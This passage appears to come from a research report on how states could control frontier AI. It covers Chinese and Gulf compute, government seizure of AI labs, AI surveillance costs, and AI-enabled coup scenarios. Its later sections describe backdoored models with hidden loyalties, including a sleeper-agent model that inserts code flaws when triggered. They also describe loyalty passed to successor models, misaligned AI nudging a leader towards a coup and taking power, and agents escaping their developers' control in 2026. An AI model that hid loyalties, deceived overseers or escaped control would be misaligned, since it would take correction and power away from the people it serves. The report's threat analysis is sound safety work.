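If the Chinese government had seized every AI chip in China at the end of 2025, it would have had less than half as much computing power as Google. Huawei's Horinger site is growing, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will have only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

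Huawei cannot fill the gap soon. Its best chip has about half the processing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The main limit on production is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's own usable supply that year would raise this only to about 11%. Huawei partly compensates by wiring hundreds of weaker chips into one system. DeepSeek used some Huawei chips in training its V4 model, released in April 2026. However, Tech Buzz China notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei did not specify whether they did the expensive initial training or the cheaper work that follows.

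Smuggling has supplied perhaps a third of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and press investigations of Chinese chip dealers to estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million, because nobody knows what share of the smuggled chips investigators have found. Trade records also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In November 2026 members of Congress were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into diverted Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

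Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which was generally legal. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. Data centres already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception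 for American companies.

The effects are already visible. The Business Times reports that Z.ai's next flagship model, planned for November, could slip to 2027, and that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). One of the newspaper's sources also partly blames the slowdown on OpenAI's and Anthropic's better defences against distillation. Tencent has delayed its next model too (EconoTimes, *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, 2026). Ahmed estimates a possible lag of up to nine months (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

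Washington could also loosen its chip export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, exported in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Efficient model design also helps China. Z.ai says its newest model, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as others three or four times its size.

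Even so, China is unlikely to build superintelligence first unless American development stalls or Chinese researchers find a much more efficient method. Stealing an American model would be quicker. China has enough chips to run many copies of stolen weights, but with a tenth of the computing power it would probably improve them more slowly than the original developer. A theft would help most if it came near the end of an intelligence explosion, or if spies also sabotaged the American project.

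### The Gulf, Europe and Russia

Other countries are much further behind. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used for the notable models in a dataset that Poleg charts.

The United Arab Emirates has come closest to running a state frontier laboratory. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023, when it was one of the strongest open models. The country has since fallen behind. K2 Think, a 2025 model from a state-founded Emirati university and the technology group G42, was built on Alibaba's Qwen. G42's chairman is also the country's national security adviser. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which builds data centres and an Arabic model.

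The Gulf states have enough money to build, but they depend on American chip licences and foreign researchers. Emirati and Saudi funds have bought minority stakes in leading American AI companies, but these do not give them the models' weights. Their best opportunity may be to seize a company's best weights if it stores them in the Gulf, where OpenAI plans to use a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi. Washington could respond to a seizure by cutting off chips, software and military protection. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could also disrupt the Gulf's AI investments.

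Europe's public programmes mostly serve scientists and smaller companies. JUPITER, Europe's largest public supercomputer, has about 24,000 advanced Nvidia chips and around 2% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The European Union wants to help fund several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Swiss public universities trained Apertus, an open model released in 2025, but it was never close to the frontier. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that all of Europe, public and private, will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026, roughly what OpenAI alone was renting a year earlier, and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. That might be enough to build a frontier model in the 2030s if governments pooled it, but they have no plan to do so. A European government could buy or take over Mistral, the French developer, but would still be behind. Its intelligence services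 could try to steal an American model, at the risk of losing the alliance with the United States.

The Russian state owns just over half of Sberbank, the bank that develops the GigaChat models. Yandex, its main domestic rival, is formally private but depends on the Kremlin's goodwill, and built one of its leading models partly from Qwen. Sanctions have cut Russia off from legal supplies of advanced chips since 2022, and the November rule also covers computing power rented to Russian companies, according to V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers*. Russia cannot realistically build a frontier model, and no American company could lawfully sell it one. Its hackers are good enough to make theft plausible, but with so few chips Russia could run a stolen model only on a small scale and would struggle to train a better one.

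### Which government could take command faster?

To bring a country's AI companies under one command, officials would have to gather the model weights, pool the chips, keep the researchers working and stop anyone from continuing development outside the project.

Beijing could order a takeover of an AI company faster. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to begin. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition private property in an emergency, and no Chinese court is likely to block a decision by the party leadership. Officials already have lists of important researchers who cannot leave the country without permission. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would start with administrative instructions, compulsory access and control over who gets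 computing power, and would formally nationalise a company only if it proved unmanageable.

Pooling the chips would take longer. They belong to many companies, state telecoms operators and local governments, and Nvidia's and Huawei's chips need different software. Ownership is less of an obstacle in the United States, where five companies own most of the computing power. Washington can cut off a model within hours, as the Fable order showed, but trying to direct the companies' research could lead to months in court, and the government cannot stop researchers from resigning. Most of the legal delay would disappear if the companies cooperated.

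A reasonable guess is that Beijing could put its main laboratories under one chain of command within weeks, while Washington would need several months against determined resistance. But Beijing's project would be much smaller than Washington's. Beijing might also damage the laboratories it took over, because good researchers who cannot emigrate can still work slowly or leave the field. According to the Cairo Review, this gradual excess of control is China's main risk, while America's is a rushed, legally improvised takeover. China's speed would matter most if its models were only a few months behind and the American government and companies spent those months fighting each other.

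## What can a state do with advanced AI that a company cannot?

A government that took command of its country's AI companies would add their models to powers it already had. The German sociologist Max Weber described the most important of those powers in a 1919 lecture, when he defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Everyone else may use force only as far as the state allows, as a security guard does when removing a trespasser.

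A company can dismiss an employee or close a customer's account. But if a customer refuses to pay, the company has to ask a court for an order, and public officials enforce it. People who dislike a chatbot's rules can stop using the chatbot, while those who dislike a law have to obey it, get it changed or leave the country, which the state may not allow.

Weber wrote that a ruler needs staff who will carry out orders, and the money and equipment to support them. Staff are expensive, and they sometimes leak secrets or refuse to act. If AI could do most of their work, a state could enforce far more of its orders than it can now. A company with the same AI would still have no legal right to give orders to the public.

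### Rules that leave out the state's own systems

A state can pass AI laws and exempt itself from them, while a company can only lobby over the laws that bind it. The European Union's AI Act, one of the strictest AI laws in the world, bans some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and tightly restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. But *Article 2*, which sets the Act's scope, excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption applies regardless of who operates the system, so it covers a contractor working for an intelligence agency as well as the agency itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left the exemption in place.

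The official reasons for the exemption, given in DATUREX's *Recital 24*, are that the EU's treaties leave national security to member states and that international law already governs defence. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so if a police force uses an intelligence agency's system to solve burglaries, that use has to comply with the Act.

Terrorism and organised crime are harder to classify. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on Verfassungsblog, points out that national security is difficult to separate from ordinary public security, and that the exemption contradicts earlier EU case law. In 2020 the EU's highest court held that governments ordering phone companies to hand over customers' data could not escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security. The court might therefore narrow the exemption.

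The Act also exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market or into service. A secret European state project could therefore avoid the Act during development, and afterwards by using the finished system only for defence. The Act would apply to a company that sold the same model to the public.

The framework convention on AI that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature has similar gaps. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its convention is aimed mainly at public authorities but excludes national defence entirely. Countries also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions.

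The convention is not yet in force. According to Eunews, it needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States but not China, and only the EU had ratified it.

Even where a law does apply, secrecy can stop people from using it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged an American surveillance law. The Supreme Court rejected the case by five votes to four because the challengers could not show that the government would intercept their own messages. The list of targets was secret, so they had little way to show this. The American government can also ask judges to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, even if the case cannot continue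 without it.

The US government is also immune from lawsuits for damages unless Congress allows them, and Congress has not allowed claims over wartime combat or over many policy judgments by officials. Companies normally have no such immunity, although military contractors sometimes share the government's.

Courts sometimes rule against intelligence agencies. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. But the case took eight years, and campaigners could bring it only after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about the programme.

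### Powers of compulsion

A government can use taxes to fund an AI project that has no customers and that most of the public dislikes. Its compulsory powers also increase the damage when an automated system makes a mistake. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian government scheme called Robodebt estimated welfare recipients' earnings with a crude automated calculation, then demanded repayment from those who seemed to have been overpaid. The method was unlawful. The government claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people who did not owe it, and could take the money from their tax refunds. A company that sent false bills on this scale would have to sue its customers to collect, and many would leave.

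Only a state can lawfully imprison people. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours after a facial recognition program wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a shoplifter. A shop using the same program could have turned him away, but it could not have jailed him.

A state can use software to replace the officials who enforce an order such as conscription. Under a 2023 Russian law, a man may not leave the country once the authorities enter his call-up notice in an electronic register. If he still fails to report, he can lose the right to drive, take out loans or register property. Border posts and banks can apply these penalties using the register, so the army need not send anyone to find him.

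Companies hold enormous amounts of personal data, mostly about their own users. A state can demand records from many companies, combine them with its own tax, border and police files, and forbid the companies to tell anyone. In early 2025 the British government reportedly served Apple with a secret order for access to encrypted backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption to British customers rather than build a way in.

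During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei noted that government agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI can combine records that may each reveal little into a detailed account of a person's life, and can do this for millions of people.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the best measurement of whether AI helps a government control its people. They matched 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local police and security agencies' purchases of facial recognition. Their data included 28,023 public-security contracts. In one, from 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

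Local security agencies in China bought more AI after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varied, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The agencies might have been planning to buy anyway, so to test whether unrest caused the purchases, the economists looked only at unrest they could predict from local weather, such as thunderstorms, at times when there was also unrest elsewhere in the country. The estimated effect was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

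To test whether the technology worked, the study compared places where the weather favoured unrest but the police had bought different amounts of AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone had no clear effect. AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought also had no clear effect, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments.

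Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs. This is direct evidence that AI can replace some of the staff that Weber thought every ruler needed. AI firms that won a contract after unrest had produced about 49% more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses.

Police did not buy AI at random, so some other local difference might explain part of the study's result. The simplest version of the one-quarter estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but the version that adjusts for population meets it. The counts of unrest come from news reports in China, where censorship is heavy, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive events. Beraja and colleagues do not believe that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

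These data on facial recognition and unrest in China end in 2020. In 2022, protests against Covid restrictions spread through several large Chinese cities despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Facial recognition made unrest less likely and helped police find protesters afterwards, but it could not stop protests when anger was widespread enough.

### Surveillance in 2025 and 2026

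Governments in many kinds of political system now use AI for surveillance. United Nations investigators reported in March 2025 that Iran was using drones and facial recognition to find women who broke its headscarf laws. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies whose users had asked ChatGPT to help design tools for monitoring social media. OpenAI did not find that ChatGPT had done the monitoring.

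Israel is an early example of a state using language models for surveillance. Journalists reported in 2025 that its military intelligence service was training a model on intercepted Palestinian conversations and storing recordings of millions of phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft found evidence for parts of the reporting and cut off some services. Although Israel is a democracy, most of the people it was monitoring cannot vote in its elections.

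In April 2025, the US immigration enforcement agency ICE agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for a system to help choose people for deportation and track their departure. Immigration agents also scan faces in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. According to a lawsuit that Illinois and Chicago filed in January 2026, agents had used it more than 100,000 times.

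London's police scanned about three million faces with live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. By their own count, this led to 962 arrests and ten false alerts. In January 2026, the British government announced that it would increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. Londoners can at least read and dispute such figures, which people in Iran cannot safely do.

Hungary shows how quickly a government can turn such tools on political opponents. In March 2025 its parliament made it possible to ban the Budapest Pride march and let police identify participants with facial recognition. By most estimates, more than 100,000 people marched anyway. Other uses remain proposals. Statewatch's *Cop out security exemptions in the artificial intelligence act* lists several from studies for EU institutions, such as monitoring how well individual migrants integrate, but Statewatch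 knows of no agency that has adopted them.

### What would it cost to read everyone's messages?

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, used human labour to watch a whole society. In the late 1980s it had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the archive that holds its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the country's population at 16 million, so there was one employee or informer for every 57 people. According to Stasi-Mediathek, Stasi officers in postal uniforms filtered all the country's letters at 15 sorting offices and picked out some for closer inspection.

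Suppose a government today wanted AI to read everything that 16 million people write to each other:

1. Each person writes 1,000 words a day. AI developers charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long, so this comes to about 1,300 tokens. Instructions to the model bring it to 1,500.
2. The model replies with 50 tokens per person per day, enough for a risk score and a short reason.
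3. Over a year, the model reads about 8.8 trillion tokens and writes about 0.3 trillion.
4. In late 2025, a small model cost about $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written. A leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, cost $5 and $25.

The table compares the results with the cost of paying the Stasi's full-time staff an assumed $40,000 a year each.

| Who does the reading | Cost per year | Cost per inhabitant |
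|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff on the Stasi's scale | $3.6 billion | $228 |
| A leading model | $51 million | $3.19 |
| A small model | $1 million | 6 cents |

Developers have usually been quick to cut the price of a given level of AI ability, so these figures probably overstate the cost in December 2026. A government that ran an open-weight model on its own chips might pay even less.

The calculation leaves out storage, spoken conversations and the work of obtaining the messages, which may be the hardest part when people use encrypted apps. The comparison with staff also favors AI, because Stasi officers did far more than read. They broke into homes, intimidated dissidents and ran criminal investigations.

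The model's errors would also create work. Suppose 16,000 of the 16 million people are organising opposition, and the model identifies 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 176,000 people, 91% of them wrongly. If each case took one officer a week to check, the government would need about 3,700 officers to check them all within a year, or 4% of the Stasi's full-time staff, though a government willing to punish innocent people could skip the checks.

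East Germany's rulers lost power despite the information the Stasi collected. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) argues that the Stasi failed to predict or suppress the revolution partly because it shared the Communist Party's ideological blind spots and gave the party a distorted picture of society. An AI system that told leaders what they wanted to hear could repeat this mistake, but it would still make individual critics easy to find and intimidate.

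### Do states serve people because they need them?

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while thousands of armed police and soldiers stood ready. The security forces did not open fire, and the East German government opened the Berlin Wall a month later. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of dependence on human cooperation is a large part of why states serve their citizens at all.

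States have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictatorships have needed people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders and may stop being loyal if the ruler harms their families. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people may do even more than elections to make governments answer to citizens.

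Oil-rich autocracies depend less on their people because oil revenue reduces their need for taxes and lets them buy the support of the army and the elite. Advanced AI could have the same effect on a much larger scale. If AI systems did most of the work, they would also generate most of the tax revenue. They could also help run the police, the army and the courts, and help predict protests and break them up before they grew.

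In the extreme case, citizens could lose every means of influencing the state even if no leader set out to seize power. Each government would fear falling behind rivals that automated faster, and AI officials would cost less than human ones and would not build power bases of their own. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws that few people could understand.

Paying everyone a dividend from AI would not solve this problem and, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, could make it worse, because citizens would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. The danger would be greatest if the government owned the most capable AI itself. If companies owned it, the government would at least have to collect taxes from them.

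The evidence from oil is disputed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more autocratic. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, but it was a stable democracy before it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Its example is encouraging for countries whose institutions are strong before AI takes over most work, but it provides little evidence about other countries.

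Voters can also have influence without being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians in many rich countries compete for their support because they vote in large numbers. This is a good reason to expect democracies to hold up better than autocracies. However, voters keep this influence only while leaders accept election results, which leaders do partly because officials and soldiers might refuse to help them stay in power after losing.

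*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose influence. Mass unemployment might cause strikes or a political backlash long before the state stopped needing workers and soldiers. People would have the most bargaining power while governments still needed them to build and run the new systems. A very fast intelligence explosion would leave them little time to use that power.

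More capable public administration would also do much good. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI might have less crime and petty corruption, collect more tax and provide better services. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping to recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. AI could help people claim benefits in any language, or check every official decision for errors like those of Robodebt. In countries where officials demand bribes for routine permits, many people would welcome a government that could do more with fewer staff.

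A state can gain these benefits while keeping its police and army under human control. A government could automate tax returns and permits but keep people in any role that involves force, though this would be somewhat less efficient. It could also train its AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as some soldiers and officials do now, but whoever directed the training would decide which orders counted as unlawful.

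## Could a leader use state-run AI to take power permanently?

A leader who decides which orders the state's AI systems refuse may no longer have to worry about being disobeyed. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly. One commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag legislators out of the chamber, but the commander did not do it. The legislators voted to end martial law within three hours, and Yoon backed down before dawn.

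Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group, using AI in place of human supporters. The paper is about deliberate seizures, while Kulveit and colleagues described how citizens could lose influence without anyone planning it. Davidson and his co-authors think an AI-enabled coup could happen even in an established democracy.

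### Why coups have needed people

More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, or over three a year, but they were very rare in mature democracies. In a military coup, officers take control suddenly, while in an executive coup, a sitting leader gradually removes the limits on his power, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez began doing this, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

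Coup plotters do not need the support of most of the army. In an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 46), Davidson explains why, drawing on the work of the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so they try to join whichever side will win. Plotters who capture the radio station and announce that the generals support them may succeed with a tenth of the army, if everyone else believes the announcement. By the same logic, a coup leader would not need robots to replace every soldier. It might be enough if 10% of an automated army obeyed him and the rest did nothing during the confusion.

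The argument for AI-enabled coups has five steps:

1. Every ruler depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate.
2. AI systems that outperform the best human experts, together with robots, could do these people's jobs.
3. Competition will push armies and companies to adopt such systems quickly.
4. Somebody has to decide whom the systems obey, and a powerful leader may be able to insist on himself.
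5. That leader could then seize power without human help, and later replace the allies he still had.

Much of this depends on machines that do not exist yet, especially robots that can replace soldiers. Davidson thinks weaker technology might be enough in some cases. For example, a president could use drones and press the regular army not to intervene. Surveillance with existing AI could help an elected leader weaken his opponents, though it would not give him absolute control.

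### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

The report names three things that would raise the risk. One is AI that openly obeys a single leader. A president might demand that AI systems throughout the government put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials might resign in protest, but the AI systems could take over their work.

A leader could also use AI with a hidden loyalty, which appears to serve an institution while secretly serving someone else. Researchers at Anthropic have built a crude version, a model that wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. Davidson said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the models of early 2025 were not capable enough to hide such a loyalty through extensive testing. He worries about later systems that do most AI research, because a model with a hidden loyalty could pass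 it on to its successors and few employees would be in a position to notice.

The last is exclusive access to the strongest models. Suppose a project has enough computing power to run 100 million copies of a model as capable as the best human strategists. A leader who diverted 1% of that power would have a million copies working on how to gain political control. Opponents with the same model could use it to anticipate his moves, so the danger comes from his having a more capable model than they do. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and a secret state programme might keep its best models to itself for much longer.

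A state project could combine all three. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the US government brings frontier AI development under a single authority in 2030. The project's director controls how the AI systems are trained, although the government formally controls everything. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and those systems build a hidden loyalty into the ones that later run the army. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, the director has robots surround the White House.

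### A robot army with two sets of instructions

Another of the scenarios needs neither a secret nor a plot. It begins during rising tension with a rival country:

1. Military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace human soldiers, under great pressure to deploy them quickly.
2. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief.
3. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first when the two conflict.
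4. The robots therefore obey some illegal orders, including orders that could enable a coup.

Davidson described on AXRP how a similar story might continue. The president would probably avoid bloodshed, since he would want people to keep seeing him as legitimate. He would ignore one legal limit, then another. When protesters came, he would order drones to clear the streets, which human soldiers might have refused to do. He would dismiss or jail officials who objected, and it would gradually become obvious that nobody could stop him.

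Governments could easily make the mistake of building autonomous military AI that simply follows orders, because current military AI already works that way. Today, human operators are responsible for keeping its use within the law. An autonomous system has no operator who might refuse an illegal order. Davidson is not confident that American law would forbid a robot army loyal to the president, but he thinks such an army would violate the spirit of the Constitution, which deliberately divides control of the military.

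A better rule is hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may give contradictory orders, and a robot may know too little to judge which is lawful. If developers trained military AI to always defer to the judges, the judges could stage a coup. The phrase "any lawful use", which Hegseth wanted in the Pentagon's AI contracts in January 2026, leaves open who decides what is lawful when a system receives an order.

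### President, general or chief executive?

The people best placed to attempt a coup have different advantages.

| Who | Main advantage | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Can demand obedience openly and claim legal authority for it | Companies control the models; legislators, judges and officials can see what is happening |
| Military commander | Already commands troops and weapons | Commands only part of the forces; has no legal claim to rule; rarely decides how developers train the AI |
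| Company chief | Gets the strongest models first | Has no authority over the army; must keep any hidden loyalty secret for years |

A head of state would have to intervene heavily in a company's work to get exclusive access to its models. But he may not need exclusive access, because the strategy of putting robots loyal to him in the army is obvious without superhuman advice. He also has little reason to act in secret, since he can present each step as a proper use of his office and defeat his critics one at a time.

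A military commander still has to win over other officers, or at least persuade them that resistance is pointless. AI could help with this even if the soldiers remained human. In one Forethought scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser for strategy. A few senior plotters gain control of it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. Officers who still talked to one another, or used AI advisers from several companies, would be harder to fool.

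A company chief faces the hardest technical problem, because he would have to keep the AI's loyalty to him hidden. Years later, somebody might run a newly invented test on an old copy of the model, or find evidence in the training records. The hidden loyalty would also have to reach the army, which will probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems instead of one general model. Contractors and security staff would be checking those systems for Chinese sabotage and might find the loyalty by accident. If his company already owned enough factories and robots, he could try to build his own force instead, but a government would have to overlook an enormous industrial build-up.

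Davidson sees arguments on both sides about whether a president or the head of a company could take power more easily. Where the state already runs the AI, a president would probably find it easier, because he needs neither secrecy nor a technical breakthrough that others lack.

### How likely is it?

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He thought several conditions were fairly likely, including a very small number of companies with superintelligent systems and weak checks on the people who run them. He thought it less likely that someone would then decide to do something outrageous and that it would work. He gave each of these two steps about 40%, or 16% for both, which he treated as roughly the same as 10%.

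While explaining the figure, he wondered whether it should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the government. If each route had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one coup would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%. But a reader who gave each of his two steps a 20% chance would get only 4%. The estimate is one specialist's judgement, and no AI-enabled coup has happened to check it against.

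In another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson guessed that the risk was 10% over 30 years, against about 2% if political trends continued and AI played no part. He gave the higher figure because he expects very fast AI progress, and because America lacks interest in regulating AI companies and has difficulty restraining the president. Spread evenly, the risk would be about 0.35% a year, but he expects most of it to fall in the period when governments and armies hand their work to AI. After that, it could rise or almost disappear, depending on what those systems are loyal to.

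He would not give a probability for a coup within five years, but he could not rule out that AI would automate AI research within three years, a few people would control superintelligence a year later, and a coup would follow a year after that. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic makes the first step more plausible than it was in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about robots, and no country is known to have replaced its soldiers with them.

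### What ended earlier dictatorships

Taking power would not guarantee keeping it. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan studied how long totalitarian governments last, meaning those that try to control nearly every part of people's lives. In extracts on Econlib (2005), he observes that the main examples were short-lived. Hitler's regime lost a war after less than 13 years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule is bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

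He thinks how long such a regime lasts depends mainly on succession, since the next leader may not share the founder's convictions. Dictators also tend to destroy their own heirs. Mao's nominated successors included Liu Shaoqi, who died in prison, and Lin Biao, who died in a plane crash, according to Prospect. Deng introduced term limits and more collective leadership to make later handovers orderly, but Xi Jinping has since ended both.

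Foreign countries make the problem worse. A regime could keep its future leaders faithful by cutting them off from the outside world, but then it would fall behind its rivals. If it lets them learn from abroad, they may see that freer countries are doing better and stop believing in the system. Caplan thought the greatest technological danger was anything that helped solve the succession problem, and the greatest political danger was a move towards world government.

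AI could help a dictator with succession. Forethought suggests that coup leaders could use AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future, possibly after their own deaths. A dictator would then not need an heir who shared his goals. However, after his death the systems would have to apply his wishes to situations he never imagined, and his relatives and generals would have strong reason to fight over who could give new instructions. The plan works best if no human can change the instructions, but a ruler might hesitate to arrange this while alive in case he wanted to change them himself.

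Dissent would probably be the easiest of the three problems to solve, because AI could automate surveillance and policing. AI would also ease Caplan's dilemma about foreign ideas. A regime could keep its officials isolated and use AI, which would not be demoralised by what it learned, to study and copy the technology of freer countries.

Foreign rivals are the hardest to remove. A dictator could control everyone in his own country and still lose a war, unless the country had a very large lead in AI. Davidson thinks such a lead is possible for the United States, and compares it with Britain during the Industrial Revolution. The British Empire's share of the world economy rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Expressed as odds, this was a rise from 1:99 to 8:92, or a little under ninefold. The same increase in odds would take America from its current share of about 25% to about 74%. But Britain's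 rise took four centuries, and the best Chinese open models trail American ones by only months.

Caplan's estimate of the risk depends heavily on how many independent countries remain. He gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand more, according to Econlib (2008). In the chapter, he lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remained. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the overall risk much lower than Caplan does. 80,000 Hours calls it "a tall order" for a regime to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

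These figures are about the whole world. A dictator who wanted only to keep one country would need a lead over his own citizens, plus nuclear weapons or a powerful ally to discourage invasion. AI could therefore make a dictatorship in one country last much longer without making world government more likely.

### Would a ruler trust the machines?

Davidson accepts that a president who knew his AI had aims of its own would be unwise to give it an army. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, argued that a company chief who trains a model to hide its loyalty learns that models can do this, so he knows it might also be hiding something from him. Filan also asked whether the heads of AI companies, who have comfortable lives, would accept even a 5% chance of handing the country to a hostile AI.

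Davidson replied that an AI able to deceive isn't necessarily inclined to, and that a leader could have much better tests than outsiders. Companies might already be releasing models despite similar doubts. But he partly agreed with the objection, accepting that a plotter would probably have to push his AI into the army faster than he otherwise would, and that a real fear of misalignment would hold him back. That fear has had more basis since agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their developers' control in 2026.

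*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues more broadly that AI will leave authoritarian states less secure. It says that AI has no sense of loyalty, sacrifice or honour, that outsiders can hack or misuse it, and that automation will leave the regime with more unemployed and angry citizens. The point about honour is weak, because a dictator needs obedience, and a sense of honour sometimes makes soldiers refuse orders. Hacking is a more serious problem for him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyberattack on an automated army may give the attacker control of it, not just disable it. An army that runs on one AI system is therefore easier to take over than an army of a million people. Dictators have often protected themselves by keeping rival forces that watch one another. They could do the same with rival AI systems, but they would then depend on more developers.

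Doubts about an AI's loyalty protect the public from a coup only if the ruler shares them. An AI that flattered him, or that had its own aims, could convince him that a coup would succeed and that it would serve him faithfully afterwards. Davidson finds it very plausible that a misaligned AI could nudge an ambitious leader towards a coup and later take power itself, though he expects most leaders who try to seize power to do so out of ordinary ambition. False confidence would make coup attempts more likely, though it would also reduce the chance of lasting human rule. That reduction is little comfort, because a failed coup can kill many people and a successful one might leave no human in charge.

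### Rival suppliers, courts and officials

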